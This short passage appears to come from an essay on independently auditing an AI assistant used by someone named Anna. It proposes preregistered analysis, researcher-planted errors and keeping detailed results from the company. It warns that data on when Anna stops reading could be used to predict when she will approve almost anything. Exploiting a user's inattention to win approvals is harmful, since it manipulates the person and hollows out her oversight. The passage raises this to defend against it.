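Outside researchers should therefore fix the weights and the analysis before they see any data, and plant the errors themselves. Families could give them the assistant's records directly. The company should not receive the detailed results, because it could use a record of when Anna stops reading to predict when she will approve almost anything.
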